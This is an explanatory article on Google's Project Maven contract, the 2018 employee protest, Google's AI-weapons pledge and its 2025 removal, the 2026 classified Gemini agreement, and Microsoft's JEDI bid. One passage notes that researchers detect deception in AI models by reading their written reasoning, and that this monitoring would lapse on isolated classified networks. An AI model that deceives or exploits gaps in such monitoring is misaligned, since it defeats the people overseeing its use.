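# Google's Project Maven protest of 2018 and tech workers' resistance to military AI

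## Google's drone-imagery contract and the employee protest of 2018

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning (software that learns to recognise things from labelled examples) to military imagery. It began in April 2017 with drone video and has since grown into a system that American commanders use to find and choose targets. Google worked on it from September 2017 until March 2019. When staff learned of the contract, thousands signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take the company out of the project and never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would let the contract lapse, and within a week it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

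The protest is probably the best-known case of technology workers pushing their employer out of military work, though Google later returned to it. The company removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now appears limited. Microsoft employees similarly opposed an army headset and a Pentagon cloud contract. How much Google's employees won in 2018 depends partly on what the company was building, which its managers did not fully explain to staff.

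### What Google supplied

The Pentagon had more drone video than it had people to watch it. The Intercept (2018) reported that its 1,100 drones were sending back a vast quantity of images from the campaign against the Islamic State. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, gives the example of five people staring at feeds all day and still missing a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed that software review the footage first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes the demonstration that persuaded the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work. For $120,000, a start-up trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Work approved the programme, and Cukor ran it day to day until late 2021.

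Maven uses computer vision. A model marks the objects in each frame of video (detection), assigns each to a class such as "vehicle" (classification), and tries to follow it from one frame to the next (tracking). A human analyst then looks at the marked objects. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron), the Gizmodo article that broke the story, reported that Maven initially aimed to cover as many as 38 categories of object. The first models were poor. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that special operators in Somalia soon stopped using them because the software processed every still image separately and its marks flickered on and off.

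Google described its role modestly in public. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data, and that the technology flagged images for human review and served "non-offensive uses only". This was true but incomplete. Anyone can download TensorFlow, but Google was also supplying its engineers' labour, which the Pentagon could not get elsewhere. By October 2017 a team of about 50 was on the project, and some of them visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would test the product from June 2018. An internal timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) gives the initial focus as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" and adds that the team was considering harder uses that the customer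 wanted.

### A quiet contract

Google won the work in September 2017. Aileen Black, who led its sales to the US government, described the competition as a five-month race among the big AI companies. ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, held the Pentagon contract, and Google worked through it on terms that blocked any press release without both sides' consent. In emails that The Intercept obtained, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried about headlines accusing Google of secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms, which Google never did.

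After the news broke, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black's email the previous September had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black also wrote that, as the programme grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, but the wording fits the whole programme's budget at least as well, and the Pentagon later requested $250 million for Maven for fiscal 2021. The only clear discrepancy is therefore the small but embarrassing one between Greene's $9 million and Black's $15 million.

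For a company of Google's size, $15 million was a small sum, and the contract mattered mainly as a way into defence computing. In the emails, Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion that the department had just announced. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

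The project's ambitions went beyond labelling trucks. Quartz, citing emails obtained by Gizmodo, reported that Google pitched a tool resembling Google Earth that would let an analyst click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near-real time. Cukor wanted much the same thing. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor had hoped first for DeepMind and then for Google Brain, the company's two AI research groups, but could get neither and settled for Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Cukor expected Google Cloud to provide both the recognition algorithms and a "Google Earth for war" to display the results.

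### The protest

Word of the project spread inside Google in late February 2018, when somebody shared details on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged; others thought the project raised questions worth discussing. Gizmodo published the story on 6 March, and a Google spokesperson confirmed the work to Fortune (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). Employees then raised their objections at a company-wide meeting, where Greene assured them that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons.

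That did not satisfy them, and the 2018 letter followed. It had more than 3,000 signatures when the press obtained it in early April, about 3,100 by outside academics' count in May, and more than 4,000 by mid-May, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while most reports put the resignations at about a dozen. One employee who resigned had concluded that they could no longer recommend working at Google to anyone.

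The signatories demanded that Google cancel Project Maven immediately, and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. IT-Online (2018) printed their argument in full. They granted that Greene's assurance excluded a narrow set of direct uses, but argued that Google was building the software for a military, and that once the military had it, the software could easily help with flying drones and launching weapons. They also argued that a company cannot outsource moral responsibility for its technology to a third party, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the customer decides what to do with the tool.

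The letter also argued that the contract would hurt Google itself. It said that the company depends on the trust of billions of users, that the public already feared biased and weaponised AI, and that a contract for military surveillance with "potentially lethal outcomes" would damage the brand and make it harder to hire. It added that the work was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, since Google's history, motto ("Don't Be Evil") and reach into people's lives set it apart.

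The moral premise, that responsibility cannot be outsourced, does not depend on what happens to Google's brand, but the business appeal to trust and recruitment holds only while users and engineers mind, and opinion can change. The reply about Microsoft and Amazon is also a business argument, because the signatories wrote that rivals' involvement did not reduce the risk to Google. They did not claim that a Google withdrawal would stop the Pentagon. This was a shrewd way to address executives, but it left open the question that critics would press hardest, which is what good a withdrawal does if the work goes ahead anyway. The signatories also did not define "warfare technology", so it was unclear whether renting ordinary computers to a military project would count.

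Academics made the case about harm to the people under the drones. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, helped write an open letter that began with more than 90 signatories, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and had over 700 by June. The text is in casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (2018). The letter mainly criticises "signature strikes", in which the military kills people whose behaviour, observed from the air over a long period, fits a pattern, without knowing of any particular thing they have done. It argues that more accurate image analysis cannot fix this, because the problem is the rule for choosing whom to kill and the lack of accountability for it.

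The academics also predicted that as commanders came to trust the recognition software, they would be tempted to reduce human review, and the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. The academics worried that Google might combine its users' personal data with military surveillance, though they did not allege that it had done so. They asked Google to end the contract, commit to keeping its engineering and its users' data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

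Google's executives defended the contract for some weeks, saying that the work was non-offensive and would help save lives. Their defence was plausible for the software as it stood in 2018. Sources familiar with the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms tagged objects but did not select targets or order strikes. A former Google employee told the same outlet, with some impatience, that colleagues had heard "drones" and "machine learning" and assumed the project involved targeted killing.

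The signatories correctly inferred, without inside knowledge, that a military customer would put the technology to military use. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt (Manson, 2026), reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, and that sorting drone footage was only the ostensible aim. Officials were saying publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. It is unclear how much of this Google's managers knew.

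On Friday 1 June 2018, at a weekly briefing for the cloud division, Greene announced that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not renew it. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) cites people at the briefing, who reported Greene saying that the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work. This is very direct evidence of the protest's effect, though Greene was addressing the people who had protested. The concession was partial, since the employees had asked for immediate cancellation and the work would continue for another nine months. The Intercept also noted that Google had not committed itself to refusing other military AI contracts. The Pentagon had put another $100 million into Maven a month after the story broke.

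### Whether better image analysis spares civilians

Maven's defenders also made a moral argument, that better image analysis should mean fewer mistaken killings. Cukor had served as an intelligence officer in Afghanistan and came away believing that American forces had plenty of firepower but knew too little about where to direct it, so they kept killing civilians, allies and their own troops by mistake. Some evidence from single incidents supports the argument about image analysis. Kraus recounts a live raid in which a Maven algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

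The most serious charge against the protesters concerns a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the American withdrawal in 2021. Maven played no part in the strike. One member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have been alive if the effort to put AI on drone feeds "had not been delayed", and blamed Google's resistance for the delay.

For the Kabul claim to be true, Google's exit must have set the programme back by enough to matter in August 2021, the software would have had to show the crew what they were missing, and the crew would have had to believe it over their own reading of the scene. The claim might be right, but nobody outside the programme can confirm it. In Maven's early days, more than half of its detections were wrong. The models improved, but the public cannot tell by how much. When a reporter for The Intercept asked for documents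 on Google's part in Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all, so the rate of false alarms remained unknown. As the academics pointed out, software that can recognise a person or a car cannot necessarily tell whether the person is a civilian.

A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people "always say it will save lives" without specifying how. Kraus answers that software can spot civilians and warning signs that humans overlook, but concedes that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear. One reason is that commanders who can find targets faster may strike more of them, including in places where civilians live, so total civilian deaths could rise even if there are fewer mistakes per strike.

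### Whether somebody else did the work

The other standard objection to the protest is that withdrawal changes nothing because another company will step in. This is hard to reconcile with the Kabul claim. Google's exit could have led to deaths in 2021 only if other companies were slow to replace it, in which case one company's refusal does make a difference. A critic can hold mild forms of both claims, but a stronger version of one requires a weaker version of the other.

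Later events mostly bore out the objection. Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards while a different company maintained them. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, which meant renting computing power without the AI products. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, also reported that the new vendor had passed Google's internal ethics review. Renting out servers is arguably not "building warfare technology", but it is harder to reconcile with the premise that a company cannot outsource responsibility for what its technology does.

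The arrangement to maintain the algorithms ended after Apple bought the company responsible early in 2020 and stopped its Maven work. There was no protest; the new owner did not want the business. Maven continued, as it had other suppliers by then. Amazon already had some Maven workloads in 2017, and both Amazon and Microsoft now deliver algorithms for the programme.

The "Google Earth for war" went to Palantir, a data-analysis company that Cukor had known since 2009. When Google announced its exit, Cukor called one of Palantir's early engineers and flew out to make a pitch. Palantir was hesitant at first because it wanted to do the analysis, not just build a display. It competed with other firms and spent about six months developing a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds on one digital map where an operator can select a target. Palantir's business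 with the Pentagon had been winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

The protest therefore changed who built the system and may have delayed it, but hardly affected whether the Pentagon got it. Cukor had regarded Google as the best team in the world, and Kraus calls its departure a major setback. The platform was not proven in a large war until 2022, when American officers used it to pass the locations of Russian forces to Ukraine, including 267 in one day. Nobody has shown how much sooner Google would have reached that point. Palantir's taking over the work was close to a defeat for employees who wanted fewer people killed from the air, though it was irrelevant to the objections of those who did not want to do the work themselves or did not want Google to do it.

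Maven is now much larger than the project the signatories protested. By Manson's account, every branch of the US military uses the Maven Smart System, which draws on more than 150 data feeds and involves more than fifty companies; NATO began using its own version in the spring of 2025. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and that adding large language models (the technology behind chatbots) had raised it to five thousand. If commanders used all of that capacity, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall at least fiftyfold to keep total civilian deaths from rising. They have used a fraction of it. In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces, supported by the Maven Smart System, struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours and about six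 thousand in the first ten days, though Manson cautioned Hendrix that the pace was not necessarily due to AI.

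## Google's pledge on AI weapons, from 2018 to the 2026 classified agreement

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told the cloud division that the Maven contract would lapse. The signatories of the 2018 letter had asked for a policy against building any warfare technology, but the principles were narrower, and Google was free to change them.

### The text of 2018

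Pichai introduced the principles in a post on Google's blog, calling them "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. They set seven objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with these principles. Pichai then listed four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy":

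- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could still go ahead if "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, along with anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- tools for collecting or using information in surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
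- anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The pledge never ruled out military customers. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) quoted Pichai's promise to keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas". His examples were cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's *AI Principles*, a standing version of the pledge, added under the exclusions that "this list may evolve".

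The headline of Kelleher's first-day report, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was fair, and most of the vagueness comes from a few words. "Principal purpose" limits the test to what a product is mainly for, so a tool with a hundred uses passes even if one of them is choosing whom to bomb. "Or implementation" seems to widen the test to how people actually use the tool, but "principal" arguably applies to that word too, in which case occasional use in a strike would not count.

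"Directly facilitate" is even harder to interpret. Before a missile strike, software usually marks an object in camera footage, an analyst identifies it, somebody nominates it as a target, a commander approves and a crew fires. Google did not specify how many of these steps had to separate its software from the injury for its help to count as indirect. As for surveillance, states routinely spy on one another and on foreigners, and no treaty sets out which methods are acceptable, so a company could defend much intelligence work as consistent with "internationally accepted norms".

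### Whether the pledge would have barred Maven

Maven's object detection prompted the pledge, so it is a good test of what the pledge ruled out. The software's immediate purpose was to sort images, and an analyst and a commander came between its detections and any strike. Read narrowly, the pledge would have allowed Google to sign the same contract again.

A broad reading of "implementation" includes what the customer does with the output. If the military uses drone footage to find people to kill, finding them faster is fairly direct help in killing them. Cukor intended to use AI for targeting, which supports this reading. The surveillance exclusion adds little, because filming a war zone from the air is common military practice.

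Pichai also gave four factors for judging technologies with several uses: how closely the technology relates to a harmful use or could be adapted to one, whether it is unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and whether Google is supplying general-purpose tools or custom work. Maven does badly on most of these, since its software was easy to adapt to targeting and Google's engineers were building it to order. But the factors are only considerations to weigh, so a poor result does not rule a project out.

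The narrow reading is probably closer to the text. It also fits Google's conduct, since the company kept working on Maven for another nine months under the new principles, although finishing an old contract is weaker evidence than signing a new one would have been. The pledge did have some effect, as Google cited it that autumn when it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI.

Google's own staff decided how to interpret its AI principles. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) has a ten-page chapter on internal governance and risk management, but the principles do not provide for an outside auditor or require Google to publish its rulings on particular contracts. Outsiders usually could not see the contracts either, as the secrecy around Maven had shown, so they had to rely on leaks to learn whether Google was keeping its promise.

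### The revision of 2025

Google removed all four exclusions on 4 February 2025. They were still on the page on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). The change was announced in Google's post *Responsible AI* by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They described it as an update to focus on "three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The post does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

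Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and bodies such as the G7 had meanwhile published frameworks for developing it safely. They also pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

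The point about general-purpose technology has some merit. A rule about a product's principal purpose suits software built for one customer, but gives little guidance on a model that can draft either a school timetable or a strike plan. Google could have written a rule about uses instead of dropping the rule altogether. The argument from competition supports working with the American military, which the 2018 text already allowed. It supports deleting the weapons exclusion only if Google wanted to be free to work on weapons.

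In its revised *AI Principles*, Google commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also promises "appropriate human oversight" so that AI fits users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Listing users' goals alongside human rights is odd in the case of military contracts, where the user's goals are what is in dispute. The benefits test was still in place on 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks* (2026) captured the page.

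Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the fundamental idea had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is half right, since the 2018 text did contain that test, in its first objective and again under the first exclusion. But the 2018 text also ruled out weapons separately, regardless of the benefits, whereas since 2025 large enough benefits can justify work on them.

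Human rights organisations objected at once. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent". Human Rights Watch, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, described the shift from refusing to build AI for weapons to supporting national security ventures as "stark". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Google did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it would place any limits on national security uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already loosened their policies for American defence and intelligence agencies during 2024.

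### The campaign of early 2026

Military use of Google's chatbot, Gemini, grew quickly after that. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform for all defence personnel, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's unclassified networks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The Pentagon also wanted models on its classified networks, under "any lawful use" terms. In February 2026 it threatened Anthropic, a rival AI company, for insisting on limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

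Within days about 250 employees, mostly at DeepMind, had signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same two lines. There was reason to hope for his support. Firstpost noted that on 25 February he had written publicly that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In 2018 he, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

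Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who worked on AI safety, organised the petition. The details of his campaign come largely from his own account, which leaves out most of what others told him in private. He had concluded that Google would not much mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers but could not do without a handful of stars, and that pressure from Dean alone might be enough. The signatories in 2018 had instead relied on numbers.

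Turner also thought that simply demanding ethics would produce a bad contract with nicer wording, so he wrote 25 pages of proposed rules for military AI. The two main standards would bar Google's AI from systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and from being used to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of investigation. The targeting rule exempted logistics, research and development, and defences against incoming munitions.

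To enforce this, Google would have the right to know which lawful uses the military intended for its systems, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist, with two seats for Google's cloud division, would advise on contracts. Its reviews could delay a deal by at most ten days. Management could overrule the body, but any such decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff.

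Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that he head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed keen but warned that an answer would take months, and Turner never received an assessment.

Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the eventual contract that Dean never threatened to resign. The inference is shaky, because Dean could have pushed hard and failed. The Pentagon was also demanding the same terms from every supplier, so Google would probably have lost the contract if it had held to Turner's standards, which Turner was willing to accept.

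The campaign did affect how some Pentagon officials saw Google. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, after Turner had asked Dean to join. People familiar with the negotiations told reporters that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the signatures made them more so. Eight years later, the 2018 protest thus still weakened the Pentagon's trust in Google somewhat, although not enough to lose it the deal.

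### The April letter and the contract

A larger group of employees wrote to Pichai in late April. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they warned that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" and asked him to refuse classified work altogether. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board with employees on it. About 600 people signed at first, including more than 18 senior staff with titles up to vice president. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number had reached around a thousand by early May, roughly a quarter of the 2018 total.

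Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) noted that Google's proposed deal already included conditions similar to Anthropic's. The employees replied that such conditions do little on a classified network, because Google cannot monitor what happens there. When a customer uses Gemini over the internet, the requests pass through Google's servers, and Google can look for abuse and cut the customer off. The Pentagon isolates its classified systems from commercial ones, so Google cannot read the questions users ask the model there or learn what they do with the answers.

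Turner, who signed the letter despite thinking total refusal was the wrong position, saw a second problem. Researchers look for deception in an AI model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. On an isolated network, nobody with the right training would be doing this unless the military built its own team. No army can let a supplier read its war plans, but that supports Turner's idea of an auditor acceptable to both sides as much as it supports having no check at all.

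News that Google had signed the 2026 classified agreement broke within about a day of the letter. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

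Legal experts told Nolan that the sentence about surveillance and weapons does not legally bind the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses a wish, and "appropriate" lets the military decide how much oversight is enough. "Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because government agencies can legally buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles. This comes close to the mass surveillance that the sentence discourages.

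Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, noted that Google must remove any safeguard built into the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's gave none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. These comparisons are tentative because OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and the rest might undermine its assurances.

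The weapons pledge might not have ruled out the 2026 agreement under its "principal purpose" test, since Gemini is plainly not a product for injuring people. But Google had also promised not to "deploy" AI in weapons, and it could hardly have kept that promise after giving up both the right to refuse such a use and the means of finding out about it. The 2025 revision had already removed this conflict by replacing the pledge with a looser test that weighs a use's benefits against its risks. Even that test is difficult to apply here, because nobody can weigh them without knowing what the use is.

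### Google's defence

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Management argued that providing access to its commercial models, on industry-standard terms, is a responsible way to support national security. Google was supplying the same general-purpose product it sells to everybody, and had not set out to build a weapon. Even the DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal to Nolan conceded that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone.

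The company could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic was discovering. Hassabis had already made the moral argument when he defended the 2025 revision. He argued that the world has become more dangerous and nobody can assume democratic values will win, so AI companies need to work with governments. A defender might add that elected officials and courts should decide what a democracy's armed forces may lawfully do, and that giving a private company a veto over military operations would also be alarming.

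Google also still has an internal review process. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. This is decent evidence that Google still turns down some projects it knows are weapons work, but under the classified agreement it will usually be unable to tell which projects are.

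The argument about industry standards is the weakest, because Google's signature helped make the terms standard. The argument about democratic control is stronger, but democratic control does not require Google to accept every lawful use. Suppliers often decline business, and a company that refuses to sell something for a given purpose has not vetoed a military operation.

### Resignations and the non-disparagement clause

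On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many colleagues did not know about Google's agreement because management had never clearly announced it. At DeepMind, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted backed a bid to unionise, Fortune (2026) reported. The bid aimed to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. The vote may not reflect opinion among DeepMind's staff as a whole.

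Turner left because of the agreement. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) covered his public account in July. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, had announced his departure in June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) takes its title from his complaint about management.

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, objected mainly to the governance. In a BBC interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), he said that Google seemed to have little insight into how the Pentagon used its AI and no control over it, and that the company's oversight was inadequate for classified work.

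Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, opposed Google's work for both the American and Israeli militaries. She wrote to colleagues that she no longer expected the technology to have a net positive effect on society. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the day after the April deal became known, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

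A Google spokesperson replied that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns. One current DeepMind employee doubted that the departures would hurt much, since plenty of people early in their careers could fill the posts.

The resignations did lead to one concession. Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the press. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts, found the same clause and protested. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on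 Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

Google has also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires. Existing contracts still contain it, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that researchers want those changed too. Until they are changed, former employees who speak out rely on an assurance that Google could withdraw.

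## Microsoft's cloud bid and army headset

Microsoft stayed in the bidding for JEDI after Google dropped out in October 2018. Some Microsoft employees published an open letter against the bid that week, and in February 2019 employees wrote another, demanding that the company cancel a contract for an army headset. Microsoft refused both times. Both programmes later failed for reasons that had little to do with the employees.

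### One cloud for the Pentagon

By mid-2018 the Pentagon had more than 500 separate clouds (computing power and storage that users reach over a network), which made it hard to share data and applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud Program*, one company would supply a general-purpose cloud for most of the department's systems. It would hold unclassified, secret and top-secret data and work even in remote war zones. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon guaranteed the winner only $1 million. JEDI was not a weapon, though officials called it a foundation for military AI. Because the 2018 letter had not defined "warfare technology", it was unclear whether the term covered JEDI.

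Google withdrew on 8 October. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the work were outside its government certifications. The second reason might have been enough by itself. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional clearance for data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, and that a sole supplier would have to handle top-secret material.

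A Google spokesman also said that the company would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had split it among several suppliers, according to a Bloomberg report that pbokelly excerpted in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018). So Google did not think its principles ruled out all military cloud work. Its ethical reason for withdrawing may still have been sincere, because a sole supplier could hardly know in advance what the military would run on its machines.

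The Microsoft employees credited Google's staff. Their anonymous letter appeared on the publishing site Medium on 12 October, the day Microsoft submitted its bid. Microsoft said it could not verify the letter, but Medium confirmed that Microsoft employees had written it, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. It is not known how many employees supported the letter.

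Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid* quotes the employees' main argument, that they had joined Microsoft to empower people and not "with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality". To the objection that another company would take the work, they replied that its workers should refuse too, since a "race to the bottom is not an ethical position". This is a better answer than the 2018 letter had offered, but it requires workers at every capable supplier to refuse. Amazon, IBM and Oracle all bid, and Oracle and IBM were then filing complaints that the terms of the competition were unfair.

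Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied later that month in "Technology and the US military", a post on the company's blog. He wrote that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, and that Microsoft would raise the ethical problems of military AI through democratic channels. Employees who objected to a project could look for other work inside the company, with help from human resources. Smith also argued that the American military answers to civilian authorities (the executive, Congress and the courts), and that companies that withdraw from the market have less chance to influence how the military uses new technology.

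The point about influence has some force, since officials probably listen more to their suppliers than to outsiders. But Smith later promised a defence forum that the military would get "all the technology we create. Full stop", according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*. Such a promise gives officials little reason to bargain with the company. The offer of a transfer was decent, but it suited separate projects better than JEDI. The Pentagon's work would run on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, so an engineer who improved Azure for hospitals might also be improving it for the Pentagon.

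### How JEDI ended

The Pentagon chose Microsoft for the JEDI cloud contract on 25 October 2019 (Doubleday, *Pentagon picks Microsoft over Amazon for JEDI cloud contract*, 2019). Amazon challenged the award in November, disputing the technical evaluation and alleging that President Trump had improperly influenced the result. Trump had publicly disparaged Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos.

In February 2020 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith ordered work on the contract to stop. DW's *Amazon wins order to halt billion-dollar military contract* (2020) reports that Amazon had to post $42 million in case the order proved wrong. The judge found that the Pentagon had misjudged the prices in the two bids, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Sides With Amazon, Orders Pentagon to Halt Work on JEDI*. The Pentagon reviewed the bids and picked Microsoft again that September, and Amazon renewed its challenge.

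The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021. Its announcement, *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, attributed the decision to evolving requirements and advances in the industry. This was partly true, since the department had started AI programmes that did not exist when it designed JEDI, and more of its users wanted to use several cloud providers. But it is unlikely that the Pentagon would have cancelled the contract in 2021 without the lawsuit.

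The best evidence is a paper that the Pentagon sent to Congress that January, described in Nextgov's *Pentagon Hints It Could Abandon the JEDI Cloud Effort* (2021). The Pentagon warned in it that if the court let Amazon pursue its claim of political interference, the litigation could last long enough to put JEDI's future in question. The court let the claim proceed in April (CSIS, *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*), and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI within three months. Microsoft (2021) also attributed the decision to the litigation and complained that one company could hold up critical military technology for years. Neither Microsoft nor the Pentagon mentioned employees.

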